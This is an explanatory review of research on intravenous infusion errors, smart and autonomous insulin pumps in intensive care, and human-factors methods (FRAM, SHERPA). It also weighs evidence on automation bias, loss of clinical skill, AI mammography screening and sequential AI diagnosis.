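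Lyons and colleagues found errors in 231 infusions (11.5%) and discrepancies in 1,065 (53.0%). An infusion could have both. Only 23 errors, affecting 1.1% of infusions, were potentially harmful, and the team judged none likely to prolong a hospital stay or do lasting damage.

Most of the 231 infusions had a problem with the medicine itself, such as its rate or the lack of a prescription. Only 24 had a procedural or documentation lapse serious enough to count as an error. The 11.5% is therefore not a subset of the 47.9% in the other paper, and adding the two would be wrong.

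In the most serious case, staff had diluted 2 g of the antibiotic vancomycin in half the proper volume of fluid, and the infusion was running too fast. The patient had pain and red lumps along the arm. In another case, a doctor had prescribed an antibiotic to be given over three hours because the patient's kidneys were working poorly. The nurses assumed this was a mistake and gave it over the usual three to five minutes. The reason was in the patient's notes, which they had not read.

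This kind of correction often helps. Nurses also corrected prescriptions that really were inaccurate, and gave fluids before a prescription existed when no doctor was available. Lyons and colleagues therefore take a Safety-II view and argue that hospitals should manage performance variability instead of trying to eliminate every deviation. The antibiotic case only partly supports this view, because it shows that a useful habit can go wrong when a nurse lacks a piece of information.

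They found no evidence that trusts with more discrepancies also had more errors. If that is correct, a hospital can't judge its medication safety from an audit of labels. But the study covered only 16 trusts and the visits were short, so it could easily have missed a modest relationship.

Comparisons with older research also need care. CHI+MED's introduction to the problem cites a study in which two thirds of medications given through an intravenous pump involved at least one error. Much of the difference from 11.5% may be because the researchers defined errors differently. Rates of potentially harmful errors are easier to compare. Two American studies with similar methods found rates of 0.4% and 3.8%, compared with 1.1% in England.

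### What smart pumps changed

Smart pumps made little difference to these figures. Lyons and colleagues found errors in 10.3% of infusions with a smart pump and 10.8% with another kind of pump, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gravity infusions, which use no pump, had errors in 21.5% of cases. They made up 8% of the sample but accounted for about 31% of the errors in infusion rate. Lyons and colleagues suggest that hospitals might benefit more, and sooner, from using fewer gravity infusions than from buying more smart pumps.

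One reason for the poor result is that the smart pumps' extra protection, which depends on a drug library, was often inactive. Of the 640 infusions on smart pumps, a third had no suitable entry in the library. Staff used the library for 356 of the remaining 424, so the protection was active in just over half of the 640. Even in those infusions, the error rate was not significantly different. Many errors were also of a kind that dose limits would not catch, such as giving a fluid that nobody had prescribed.

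These findings do not prove that smart pumps are useless, because the method misses errors that the pumps prevent. If a nurse enters ten times the intended rate, the pump blocks it, and she corrects the number, an observer who arrives an hour later sees a correct infusion and records no error. A day in each area is also too short to catch rare, severe overdoses. Lyons and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and add that they did not design the study to test for differences between pumps.

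The study does support more attention to how hospitals set up the pumps. HSSIB, England's health services safety investigator, has published safety observations from 2020 that call for a system to control the configuration of drug libraries and for better ways to train staff on such devices.

Blandford, Furniss and colleagues (2020) describe the second phase of ECLIPSE in the final report, *Intravenous infusion practices across England and their impact on patient safety*. A single researcher carried out each in-depth study, at five of the original sites, to learn more about the causes of error and how staff kept patients safe. The report repeats the conclusion that smart pumps had little effect as hospitals were using them. During the project, Furniss declared personal fees from Becton, Dickinson and Company/CareFusion, which makes infusion pumps, though this conclusion was unfavourable to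 pump manufacturers.

### Linking pumps to the patient's record

Lyons and colleagues suggested that smart pumps might prevent more errors if hospitals connected them to barcode scanners and electronic prescriptions. Few English hospitals had such connections, but Furniss studied one example in an intensive care unit. In *The devil is in the detail*, Furniss, Dean Franklin and Blandford (2019) call it a closed-loop documentation system. The hospital had linked its smart pumps to the electronic system for prescribing medicines and recording their administration, so staff could monitor the rate, the volume and any extra doses in real time. "Closed-loop" here refers to the documentation, not to a pump that adjusts the treatment itself.

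Furniss and his co-authors used DiCoT again. They spent 37 hours on the unit, watched staff administer 23 infusions, talked to clinicians and interviewed two managers. They concluded that the system both contributed to patient safety and compromised it. The link showed what the pumps were delivering in real time, but it also created new risks for nurses to manage at the bedside and for managers to manage across the unit.

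In ECLIPSE, the most common gap in administration records was a missing start time, and automatic records from linked pumps could help to fill gaps like that. But if somebody connected a pump to the wrong prescription, staff could see a complete, up-to-date record of the wrong treatment. The study of linked pumps covered 23 infusions on one unit and had no comparison with the time before the link, so it can identify risks of this sort but cannot show whether patients were safer overall.

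## The SAM study of a self-adjusting infusion pump

The linked pumps that Furniss studied in intensive care recorded treatment automatically but did not adjust it. After moving to Human Reliability Associates, he worked on Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM), a project that examined how a self-adjusting pump might fit into the work of an intensive care unit. The researchers did not test a working autonomous pump, so their conclusions about such pumps are predictions, based largely on how staff gave infusions without them.

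### The project and the imagined pump

Mark Sujan, a human factors researcher then at Human Reliability Associates, led SAM. The money came from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, in which the University of York and Lloyd's Register Foundation were partners. SAM's other partners were NHS Digital, a national body responsible for health service IT, and clinicians at Royal Derby Hospital. Furniss and Sujan ran the FRAM analysis together, and Furniss was lead author of the paper on it.

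According to the Health Research Authority's *Safety assurance of autonomous IV medication management systems (SAM)*, an ethics committee gave the proposed study an unfavourable opinion in November 2018. The proposal included testing safety methods on a prototype with simulated data. The team carried out the FRAM work as a service improvement and the interviews as a service evaluation, both with local hospital approval.

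In *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020) adapted a scale from the car industry to describe what a future pump might do. The scale runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). They put current smart pumps at level 2 because these can check things such as the drug and the patient's identity. A level 5 pump would start from a clinical guideline, monitor the patient's response to the drug, and change the treatment accordingly.

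The study's reference case is a 68-year-old with type 2 diabetes who has developed sepsis from pneumonia and needs intravenous insulin. At present, a nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand, programs the pump and starts it, then reviews the blood sugar results and adjusts the rate as the protocol requires. The level 5 pump would check the patient, nurse, prescription and syringe by barcode, program itself, and start without final human confirmation. It would measure blood sugar continuously, learn how much insulin the patient needed, and change the rate before blood sugar went out of range.

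Even this pump would change the rate only within programmed limits, and staff would still prescribe the insulin and load the syringe. The Derby unit used paper prescription charts, so it would have needed electronic prescribing before a pump could check a prescription by itself.

The team chose insulin partly because the protocol is fairly straightforward. SAM was mainly about the work around the algorithm, such as who takes over when it fails. A hospital trial of automated insulin delivery could show how well an algorithm controls blood sugar, but it would answer questions about that work only if the researchers also studied the staff.

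### Mapping infusions with FRAM

Furniss had used FRAM in his doctoral research to explain how practitioners choose methods. Hollnagel first proposed it in 2004 as a model of accidents, and by 2012 had turned it into a method for studying everyday work as well. The six aspects of one function, starting an infusion, might look like this:

| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What sets the function going | An order for the drug |
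| Output | What the function produces | The drug running into the patient |
| Precondition | What must be true first | A working line into a vein |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | A nurse, a pump and the drug |
| Control | What guides or limits it | The prescription and the pump's dose limits |
| Time | When it has to happen | Every six hours, for some antibiotics |

The analyst describes every function in this way and then links them, because the output of one can be an input, a control or any other aspect of the next. *Procedure for procedures* (2018), a presentation on FRAM, gives the example of a ward round. It begins once the nurses and the doctor are ready and have managed to meet, two conditions that a timetable giving only the hour would leave out.

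Finally, the analyst asks how each function varies and how that variation affects the others. "Resonance" in the method's name means that small variations in several functions can combine into a large effect, even if none of them would matter alone. FRAM also assumes that success and failure both come from everyday adjustments, known as performance variability.

In *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020) applied FRAM to a 20-bed intensive care unit. They built the model over roughly monthly meetings from September 2018 to May 2019, in which the clinicians explained the process to the others and demonstrated the pumps and IT systems.

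The finished model has 38 functions in seven areas: ordering the drug, preparing it, giving it, double checking, monitoring and documentation, dealing with patients and visitors, and the wider work of the unit. The paper's counts for the separate areas add up to 37. Giving the drug has 13 functions. Preparation has nine, but it varied less than it might elsewhere because the unit bought many high-risk drugs ready-made.

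A verbal order shows how variation passes from one function to the next. Suppose a doctor is putting a line into a patient who urgently needs a drug, and tells the nurse what to give instead of stopping to write it down. The patient gets the drug sooner, but the output of the ordering function is now speech, so the later functions have no document to work from. The nurse prepares the drug from what she heard. A colleague who arrives to double check has no prescription to compare with the syringe, so if the drug is high-risk, two nurses should hear the order. The nurse records the dose in her own notes. She also has to make sure the doctor writes the prescription afterwards.

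The double check varied even when there was a prescription. Nurses were supposed to check each other's infusions but also to stay with their own patients. Sometimes they skipped the check, did it together instead of independently, or did it after the infusion had started. A nurse who felt uneasy about an unfamiliar drug might ask for a thorough check, and a colleague who thought she looked stressed might insist on one. An experienced nurse giving a low-risk drug might get only a quick confirmation.

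Nurses also had to decide which infusion went first. A very sick patient might be on 10 to 20 at once, with too few lines for all of them, and some drugs could not share a line. Nurses ran short infusions first, gave priority to critical drugs, or ran a drug faster than normal to make room for another. They might use an access site that showed early signs of infection if delaying an urgent drug would be worse. A sudden rise in blood sugar could move insulin up the order. A pump that responded only to blood sugar would not take into account the other drugs that needed the line.

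### Why the analysis left out failure modes

A conventional safety analysis would list failures, such as a nurse omitting a check or choosing the wrong drug. Furniss and Sujan knew how to do that kind of analysis, but the team deliberately left such failures out of the FRAM analysis. Furniss and colleagues argue that calling an action a "failure" already judges it. An analyst who records a brief double check as a failure may never ask what the nurse gained by keeping it brief, such as more time with her own patient. The team wanted to understand the conflict behind the behaviour before deciding whether anyone should stop it.

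This helped them see why sensible people break rules. But a hospital deciding whether nurses may use a site with early signs of infection also needs to know how often the practice harms patients, and the FRAM model contains no such figures. Furniss and colleagues accept that failure modes are important and that a comprehensive analysis might include them.

The model also has little independent confirmation. All its authors were both investigators and participants, and the clinical knowledge came mostly from one nurse on the project team. This probably made awkward practices easier to discuss, but a larger group might have described the unit differently. A FRAM study of a neonatal unit in Turkey produced similar functions, with more emphasis on preparation and less on verbal orders and double checks. Furniss and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the settings and partly to the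 analysts.

### Drugs given before a prescription

The team also found that nurses sometimes gave a drug before any doctor had ordered it, even verbally. For example, if a continuous infusion was running out and no doctor was available to reorder it, a nurse might continue it and expect the order to follow. A nurse might also notice before the doctor that a patient needed fluids.

This was against hospital rules, but nurses first considered how risky and how urgent the drug was, and how easily they could find a doctor. An experienced nurse saw less risk in continuing a mild drug that the patient was already receiving than in starting a potent new one.

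A designer who knew only the official procedure might build a pump that would not start without a prescription. Furniss and colleagues warn that this could be disastrous in an urgent case. Sujan and colleagues suggest that the pump should normally require an electronic order but let the nurse override this requirement, and then remind the doctor to complete the order.

Furniss describes a similar idea in Human Reliability Associates' *AI Agents and Human Performance*, an undated blog post he drafted with an AI assistant. A nurse would record that she was giving an unprescribed drug, and the system would immediately flag it for a doctor to review and authorise. But the nurses told the team that this could not go into the design. They were uncomfortable even telling management about the practice, because they expected managers to "double down and exclude it".

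Furniss recalled this several years later, and he was describing what nurses expected managers to do, not what any manager did. The practice was not entirely secret, since the 2020 paper describes it and three of the people who wrote that paper worked for the hospital trust. Still, the nurses had reason to be careful. When a doctor writes up a prescription afterwards, the breach may be hard to see in the paperwork. An electronic override would record every breach, probably with the time and the nurse's name. The feature would be easy to build, but nurses would have to trust managers not to use the records against them.

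### Handing control back to a nurse

An autonomous pump would also need to detect when it could no longer manage the patient and hand over control. Sujan and colleagues divide this handover into four decisions: when to hand over, to whom, what to tell them, and how.

In the reference case, the patient's blood sugar might not fall even as the pump gives more insulin. If the pump alerts the nurse only once it has clearly failed, she takes over a patient who may already be in trouble. If it predicts the failure, she has time to prepare, but some warnings will be false. In *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022), a member of the hospital's education staff illustrates the difficulty with a pump that has reached four millilitres of insulin an hour when staff planned to give one or two. After 15 minutes the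 blood sugar is still very high, and the staff member asks whether the pump should go up to six, eight or 12 before it alerts the nurse.

The nurse at the bedside is the obvious person to alert, but the problem might need a doctor who is elsewhere. Either would need to know more than that the pump could no longer handle the situation. In an example from Sujan and Furniss's team, the pump sounds an alarm and puts an alert on the electronic record, and the nurse can see the reason for the alert, the history of the insulin doses, and the pump's projection of what will happen next. Staff in intensive care could easily miss another alarm, because by one estimate each of them may hear over 1,000 per shift. The team therefore recommends borrowing methods for prioritising alarms from industrial control rooms.

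They compare this with self-driving cars, where one study found that a driver can need up to eight seconds to regain full control. Blood sugar changes more slowly than traffic, so a nurse would normally have longer. But she would also have to work out what the pump had been doing and how the patient's other treatments might have affected it.

Between handovers, the nurse would supervise the pump rather than operate it. Nurses already need to know how to load and program a pump and respond to a fairly small number of faults. With a level 5 pump, they would also need to know its weaknesses and recognise when a patient was outside the conditions it was designed for. In one example, the pump estimates a 70% chance that the patient needs a different insulin scale and a 30% chance that the current one is right. It starts the change and displays an uncertainty marker, and the nurse has to judge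 whether the change is right while it is already under way.

The new role could also leave the nurse with less information for judging the pump's adjustments. One intensive care nurse said in an interview that automatic adjustment would save only seconds, because she already checks the pumps while she assesses the patient. A nurse who no longer had to go to the pump might have fewer reasons to look at the patient. Automation bias and loss of skill could also make supervision harder.

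### What each method can find

Besides FRAM, the team used SHERPA, in which analysts break a task into steps and identify how each could fail, and NHS Digital's SMART approach, which is based on bow-tie diagrams. A bow-tie diagram shows a hazard in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right, along with the controls that should prevent the hazard or limit the harm. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* describes the three approaches as complementary.

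The verbal order shows how they differ:

| Method | What it can reveal about a verbal order | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| FRAM | Why the doctor gives it aloud, and the extra work this creates for the nurse | How likely a particular mistake is, and how much harm it would do |
| SHERPA | The steps that could go wrong, such as mishearing the dose or omitting the double check | Why departing from the procedure may help the patient |
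| Bow-tie | Which controls should stop a misheard order from becoming a wrong dose, or a wrong dose from causing harm | Useful adjustments, and interactions that are not part of the chosen hazard |

For an autonomous pump, SHERPA might lead the team to ask what happens if a nurse misses an alert, and a bow-tie might show that nothing else would then prevent an overdose. FRAM is better suited to finding that the nurse is away from the bedside because she is double-checking a colleague's infusion. A hospital that used only one of the three methods would probably miss something important.

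These differences partly reflect habit. Analysts usually use SHERPA to look for errors and FRAM to study how work succeeds, but they can use either for both. Sujan, Lounsbury and Pickup (2024), in *What kinds of insights do Safety-I and Safety-II approaches provide*, also treat the two perspectives as complementary. All three methods depend on what staff are willing to disclose. If the Derby nurses had kept quiet about unprescribed drugs, an analyst could have completed every diagram without learning of them.

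### Interviews and recommendations

Sujan and colleagues based their 2022 paper, which Furniss did not co-write, on interviews with 26 people between May and November 2019. The interviewees were 13 hospital staff, four former intensive care patients, five technology developers and four people involved in regulation or standards. The interviews lasted 20 to 45 minutes and used the insulin pump as their example.

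Patients and staff were generally positive about AI, often because they trusted the health service to use only safe technology. But all four patients valued the company of nurses. One said they would know the machines were doing a good job but would still need human contact. Managers might use the time saved at the pump to send nurses elsewhere, and patients would then see less of them.

Staff also worried about blame. Some people thought a detailed electronic log would make incidents easier to investigate, but others expected the clinician to be held responsible by default. One nurse asked whether it would be good enough to tell a coroner that the pump had not warned her. The nurses who did not want an override built into the system were similarly worried about what a record might mean for them.

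Developers and regulators mostly wanted to build on existing safety standards. One participant guessed that about 80% of current practice for medical devices would also apply to AI. The hardest remaining problem was a system that keeps learning after approval. One option was to lock the algorithm and release a new version only after testing, but this might be too slow if someone found a fault or the pump had to adapt to a new situation.

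The interviews show the range of concerns better than how common each one is. The patients and staff all came from one hospital, and none had used the pump they were discussing.

The University of York summarises the recommendations from SAM in six points:

- Developers should consider the patient's experience and relationship with clinicians.
- Training should help clinicians to keep their core skills and teach them the limits of AI.
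- Healthcare providers should consider creating specialist AI roles.
- Hazard analysis should cover the whole clinical pathway or system.
- Developers should design for handover, for staff awareness of what is happening, and for variation in how people work.
- Regulators should promote existing good practice and set up an integrated framework for governing the safety of healthcare AI.

The fourth and fifth follow most directly from the work in Derby, where a pump could calculate the right dose and still disrupt urgent treatment by not starting. The case for specialist roles is more speculative. Sujan and Furniss's team raised the possibility of an "AI nurse specialist", but a specialist away from the bedside would still have to rely on the patient's own nurse to notice that something was wrong.

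## Arguments about AI in patient care and how they stand up

Before the main SAM papers appeared, the team published a short paper about AI in health care as a whole. *Human factors challenges for the safe use of artificial intelligence* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2019) argues that an accurate AI system is not necessarily safe to use on patients. Sujan, Furniss and two patients from Derby, Kath and Howard Grundy, developed the idea. The Grundys wrote the first draft, Sujan revised it, and all nine authors reviewed and contributed to the text.

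### Why accuracy is not enough

The argument starts with how developers test AI. Most of the studies available in 2019 compared an algorithm with clinicians on one narrow task, such as identifying skin cancer in a photograph. The algorithm often did better, but many samples were small and few researchers had tried a system on new patients as they came in. Performance could be weaker in independent tests. An audit of 23 symptom checkers for patients found that they put the correct diagnosis first in only about a third of test cases.

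Clinicians and AI will usually work together. A test of the algorithm alone leaves out the clinician who reads its output, decides whether to believe it, and acts or fails to act.

Sujan and colleagues also reject the assumption that a machine can take over one task without changing the rest of the work. For example, an autonomous insulin pump can only account for recorded drugs. If a nurse gives a drug urgently and writes it down later, the delay may not matter much today, but an autonomous pump could adjust the insulin before the drug is recorded. Control of the insulin would then depend on record-keeping, and the ECLIPSE observers had found gaps in such records.

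If all this is right, hospitals need evidence about the whole arrangement of people and AI, though the algorithm still has to be accurate. Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024), in *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, point out that hospitals already have systems without AI that identify many patients who are getting worse, but staff do not always step up treatment. A more accurate detector would do little for these patients if the delay comes after they are identified.

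Habli and colleagues also discuss ambulance control rooms, where Furniss and Blandford developed DiCoT. Call handlers miss more than a quarter of cardiac arrests. Developers have built AI that recognises them accurately in past calls, but this has not led to a demonstrable improvement in practice. Habli and colleagues suggest that AI might help more by making a distressed caller's speech or a poor phone line easier to understand. To suggest this, an analyst would have to know what call handlers find difficult.

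### Automation bias

Automation bias means relying on an automated system even when its output is wrong or missing. One example in the 2019 paper is a 1985 China Airlines flight near San Francisco. An engine on the Boeing 747 failed, and the autopilot compensated without alerting the pilots. They discovered the failure only when they disengaged the autopilot and the aircraft rolled into an uncontrolled dive.

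The closest medical example is a study of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians who were not cardiologists interpreted the recordings more accurately when a computer classified them correctly. When the computer was wrong, the clinicians' accuracy fell from 56% to 48%. In another study, electronic prescribing software reduced errors when it worked correctly, but increased them by about a third when it gave wrong advice or missed a problem.

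These clinicians might still be more accurate with the computer. Suppose correct advice raised their accuracy by ten percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by eight. The computer would then raise their average accuracy unless it was wrong more than about 55% of the time. But if it kept missing the same rare and dangerous condition, patients with that condition would be worse off even while overall accuracy rose.

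More recent research also suggests that people cope badly with wrong advice from AI. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study that linked inaccurate AI to bad decisions by its users. The researchers concluded that good AI performance and brief training are not enough, and that organisations should evaluate the algorithm and its users together. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* presents one such method, Joint Activity Testing, which measures how people perform on increasingly difficult problems when the AI is strong, mediocre or poor. Its developers found that experts often struggle to recognise and recover from AI mistakes. This kind of test shows what happens after a mistake, but a hospital would also need to know how often its AI makes mistakes.

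### Breast screening in Sweden

The 2019 paper also cites an early study of mammograms, in which expert radiologists sometimes did worse when software highlighted areas for them to examine. A much larger trial has since tested AI in Sweden's national screening programme, and its results favour AI.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports on the MASAI trial, which randomised 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the standard practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

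The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 women compared with 93. That difference could easily be due to chance, but Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, and they did. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI-supported screening also detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

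MASAI provides the kind of evidence that Sujan and Furniss's team had asked for. It shows that automation bias need not cancel out the benefits of AI in routine care. It also fits their view that researchers should test the whole arrangement, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial. A clinic that let the AI clear low-risk images by itself could not rely on this result.

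### Loss of skill

A trial like MASAI can't easily show what happens to radiologists' skills over a career. The 2019 paper raises the question of whether radiographers will lose expertise if AI shows them only selected images instead of the full range they see now. It also describes a possible vicious circle, since developers often train and check algorithms against human readings, which could get worse as people lose practice.

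The best-known evidence so far comes from colonoscopy. *Artificial intelligence is there "falling asleep" the brain* (Williams, 2026) describes a study of 19 endoscopists who had each done at least 2,000 procedures. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI to help identify adenomas, a type of benign polyp, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate in procedures without AI was 22.4%, according to Huxiu's *AI时代，我们正在把判断外包* (2026), an essay on a Chinese news site about handing judgement over to AI.

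A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients. But the study was observational, so something else may have changed, such as which patients had a colonoscopy without AI. The study supports the concern about skill but doesn't prove that AI caused the decline.

Many clinicians share the concern. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, cites a survey of American health workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that the studies it covered seldom mentioned loss of skill and had not systematically tested for it over time.

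Some skills may also stop being necessary. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to, because they can treat many of those complications without open surgery. This is a fair objection to treating every lost skill as a loss to patients. But the old skill was still useful until the new techniques could replace it, and a hospital can't know in advance how long AI will take to replace a skill.

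### What Microsoft's result changes

The strongest recent challenge to the 2019 argument comes from diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case in steps instead of receiving all the facts at once. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that an "orchestrator" coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts. The system chooses what to ask about the patient's history, decides which examination findings matter, orders tests, and revises its hypotheses as results arrive.

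EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results:

| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

The 2019 description of how developers test AI is now out of date in this respect, because diagnosing a patient from the first question to the last test is not a narrow task. The emergency cases are probably the better guide to ordinary work, because the complex cases were very unusual and a generalist in a hospital could have asked a specialist for help.

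The physicians worked alone rather than in specialist teams, and the test did not measure treatment or patient outcomes. On a ward, a patient may be too confused to answer, a test may take hours, and a nurse may notice something that nobody thought to ask about. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently. The study would use real patients instead of simulated cases, but it would still compare the AI with doctors rather than test doctors who use it.

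The result also makes human oversight harder to justify without evidence. MAI-DxO was wrong in 17% of the complex cases. A physician who would solve only 36% of them alone might not recognise which diagnoses were wrong, and might overrule some that were right. Checking a diagnosis may well be easier than producing one, so the combination could still do better than the system alone. Sujan and Furniss's team asked for tests of AI in use because nobody can infer from an algorithm's score how well people and AI will perform together. The benefit of adding a doctor needs testing for the same reason.

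### Safety critical task analysis and SHERPA

Furniss now works mainly on industrial safety as a consultant at Human Reliability. The company offers consultancy to the process industry, which includes chemical plants and refineries, and to pharmaceutical manufacturers. He led the development of its training academy, which runs courses online and in person. He specialises in safety critical task analysis, which examines how people could fail in tasks where a mistake might cause a major accident. The British regulator requires this kind of analysis at sites with major accident hazards.

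The firm's managing director, David Embrey, developed the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA). He published it in 1986, and it became the basis for safety critical task analysis. At each step of a task, the analyst looks for possible failures, such as omitting the step, doing it too late, or doing it to the wrong equipment. She then considers the consequences and the performance influencing factors, which are conditions such as time pressure or poor training that make a failure more or less likely, and recommends changes to the equipment, the procedure or the training.

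SHERPA already let analysts assign a step to a machine. In *AI Agents and Human Performance*, his undated post for Human Reliability Associates, Furniss proposes extending it to work that people share with AI. He drafted the post with Anthropic's AI assistant Claude, which also helped structure the argument and find gaps in its logic. He supplied the framework, the stories and the expertise, and approved the final text.

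### The proposal for shared work

Furniss wants analysts to begin with work-as-done, meaning how people actually do the work. His example is the unprescribed drugs in Derby, and he says a system that blocked them might have pushed nurses into new workarounds. The analyst then maps the human and AI steps together. In the post's example, an industrial task goes from three steps (an operator checks a reading, then adjusts a valve, and a supervisor approves the change) to seven when AI is added.

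Next, the analyst looks for three classes of failure:

- **AI failures** include false but plausible output, miscalculation and bias from training data. Furniss had heard of an AI system that searched incident records and returned hundreds of "glass-related" incidents, when the reports merely mentioned equipment with glass parts.
- **Interaction failures** include automation bias, boredom, loss of skill, and confusion about what the AI is doing. People may also bypass its safeguards, often for good operational reasons.
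- **Design failures** include rigid systems, decisions that nobody can understand, and jobs that require a person to monitor for longer than anyone can.

Furniss does not work through the seven steps, but an analyst might fill them in like this:

| Step | A possible failure | Class | What to ask about the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI monitors the reading | It treats a faulty sensor's reading as normal | AI | Would a partial failure be obvious? |
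| 2. AI alerts the operator | The operator misses a rare alert | Interaction | How often does the system need a response? |
| 3. Operator reviews the recommendation | She accepts wrong advice | Interaction | Does the AI show its reasons and its confidence? |
| 4. Operator confirms or overrides | The system has no option for an unusual but safe action | Design | Can staff talk openly about departures from procedure? |
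| 5. AI makes the adjustment | It calculates the wrong valve setting | AI | Can the operator stop it in time? |
| 6. Operator monitors the result | Her attention drifts after weeks without a fault | Interaction | How hard is it to take over manually? |
| 7. Supervisor reviews the log and approves | He approves a log too long to read properly | Design | How much time does he have? |

The map makes some problems easy to see. The operator used to read the instrument and move the valve, but now only checks what the AI does. She loses regular practice at both tasks, which she may need to do if the AI fails. The supervisor still approves the change after it has been made, so his review may catch a mistake but cannot prevent it.

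Furniss also mentions military AI when he discusses misidentification. He calls the prospect of automated warfare frightening but says it "unfortunately feels inevitable", and he asks how confident a targeting system would need to be. He does not develop these remarks into a position on military policy or the wider risks of AI.

### How far to trust the method

The proposal is sensible, but Furniss reports no trial of it. A useful test would have two groups of analysts assess the same AI system, one using the original SHERPA and the other the extended version, and then compare their predictions with the failures that later occurred. Without such a test, analysts can't know whether the new categories help them find more problems or only rename familiar ones. The firm also has a commercial interest, since it offers SHERPA as software and the post ends by inviting potential clients to get in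 touch.

The method also depends on experts foreseeing failures. They can ask whether an operator might miss an alert, because people have missed alerts for decades. They are less likely to predict an unfamiliar error, such as the one with the glass parts, before someone has seen it happen. An analyst could ask an AI system for more ideas, but Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, warns that AI assistance in safety analysis may introduce blind spots that become visible only after an incident. So a hospital or factory would still need trials and incident reports, even after a good SHERPA analysis.

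### What human oversight can deliver

Furniss draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which described how automation turns operators into monitors. People monitor poorly when they rarely need to intervene, and they may have to take over at the worst moment, with less practice than before. In a study cited in the 2019 paper, 49 experienced drivers spent a week using a partly autonomous car for a 30-minute commute. The researchers had explained the car's limits, yet by the end of the week most drivers were spending about 80% of the time on their phones or reading.

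If Furniss is right about this, four of the seven steps in his own example are weak safeguards, because they depend on the operator or supervisor checking the AI. Health care has the same problem. Habli and colleagues report that NHS guidance requires a human to make the final decision when clinicians use AI. The clinician can either recheck every case, which removes much of the benefit of using AI, or trust the system and take the blame when it is wrong.

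Furniss proposes deliberately designing how work is divided between people and AI. The designer should move decisions between them, add checks or change how information flows, and then analyse the new arrangement again. He argues that the aim should be work people can do safely over the long term, and that efficiency alone is a poor guide. But he gives no rule for deciding which tasks a person should keep.

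Habli and colleagues describe one possibility, called decision referral, in which the AI makes the decisions it can make with high certainty, nobody rechecks them, and clinicians handle the rest. This spares clinicians from watching a machine that is nearly always right, but it also takes away the easy cases trainees learn from, which could worsen the loss of skill. In MASAI, radiologists still read images themselves and did far less work in total.

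In the seven-step example, a designer could similarly ask the operator to judge the reading before she sees the AI's recommendation. That would keep her involved, though it would take longer and might be impractical if readings changed every few seconds. The site could also include wrong recommendations in simulator exercises and count how many she catches. If she misses most of them, the site should not treat her approval as a safeguard.
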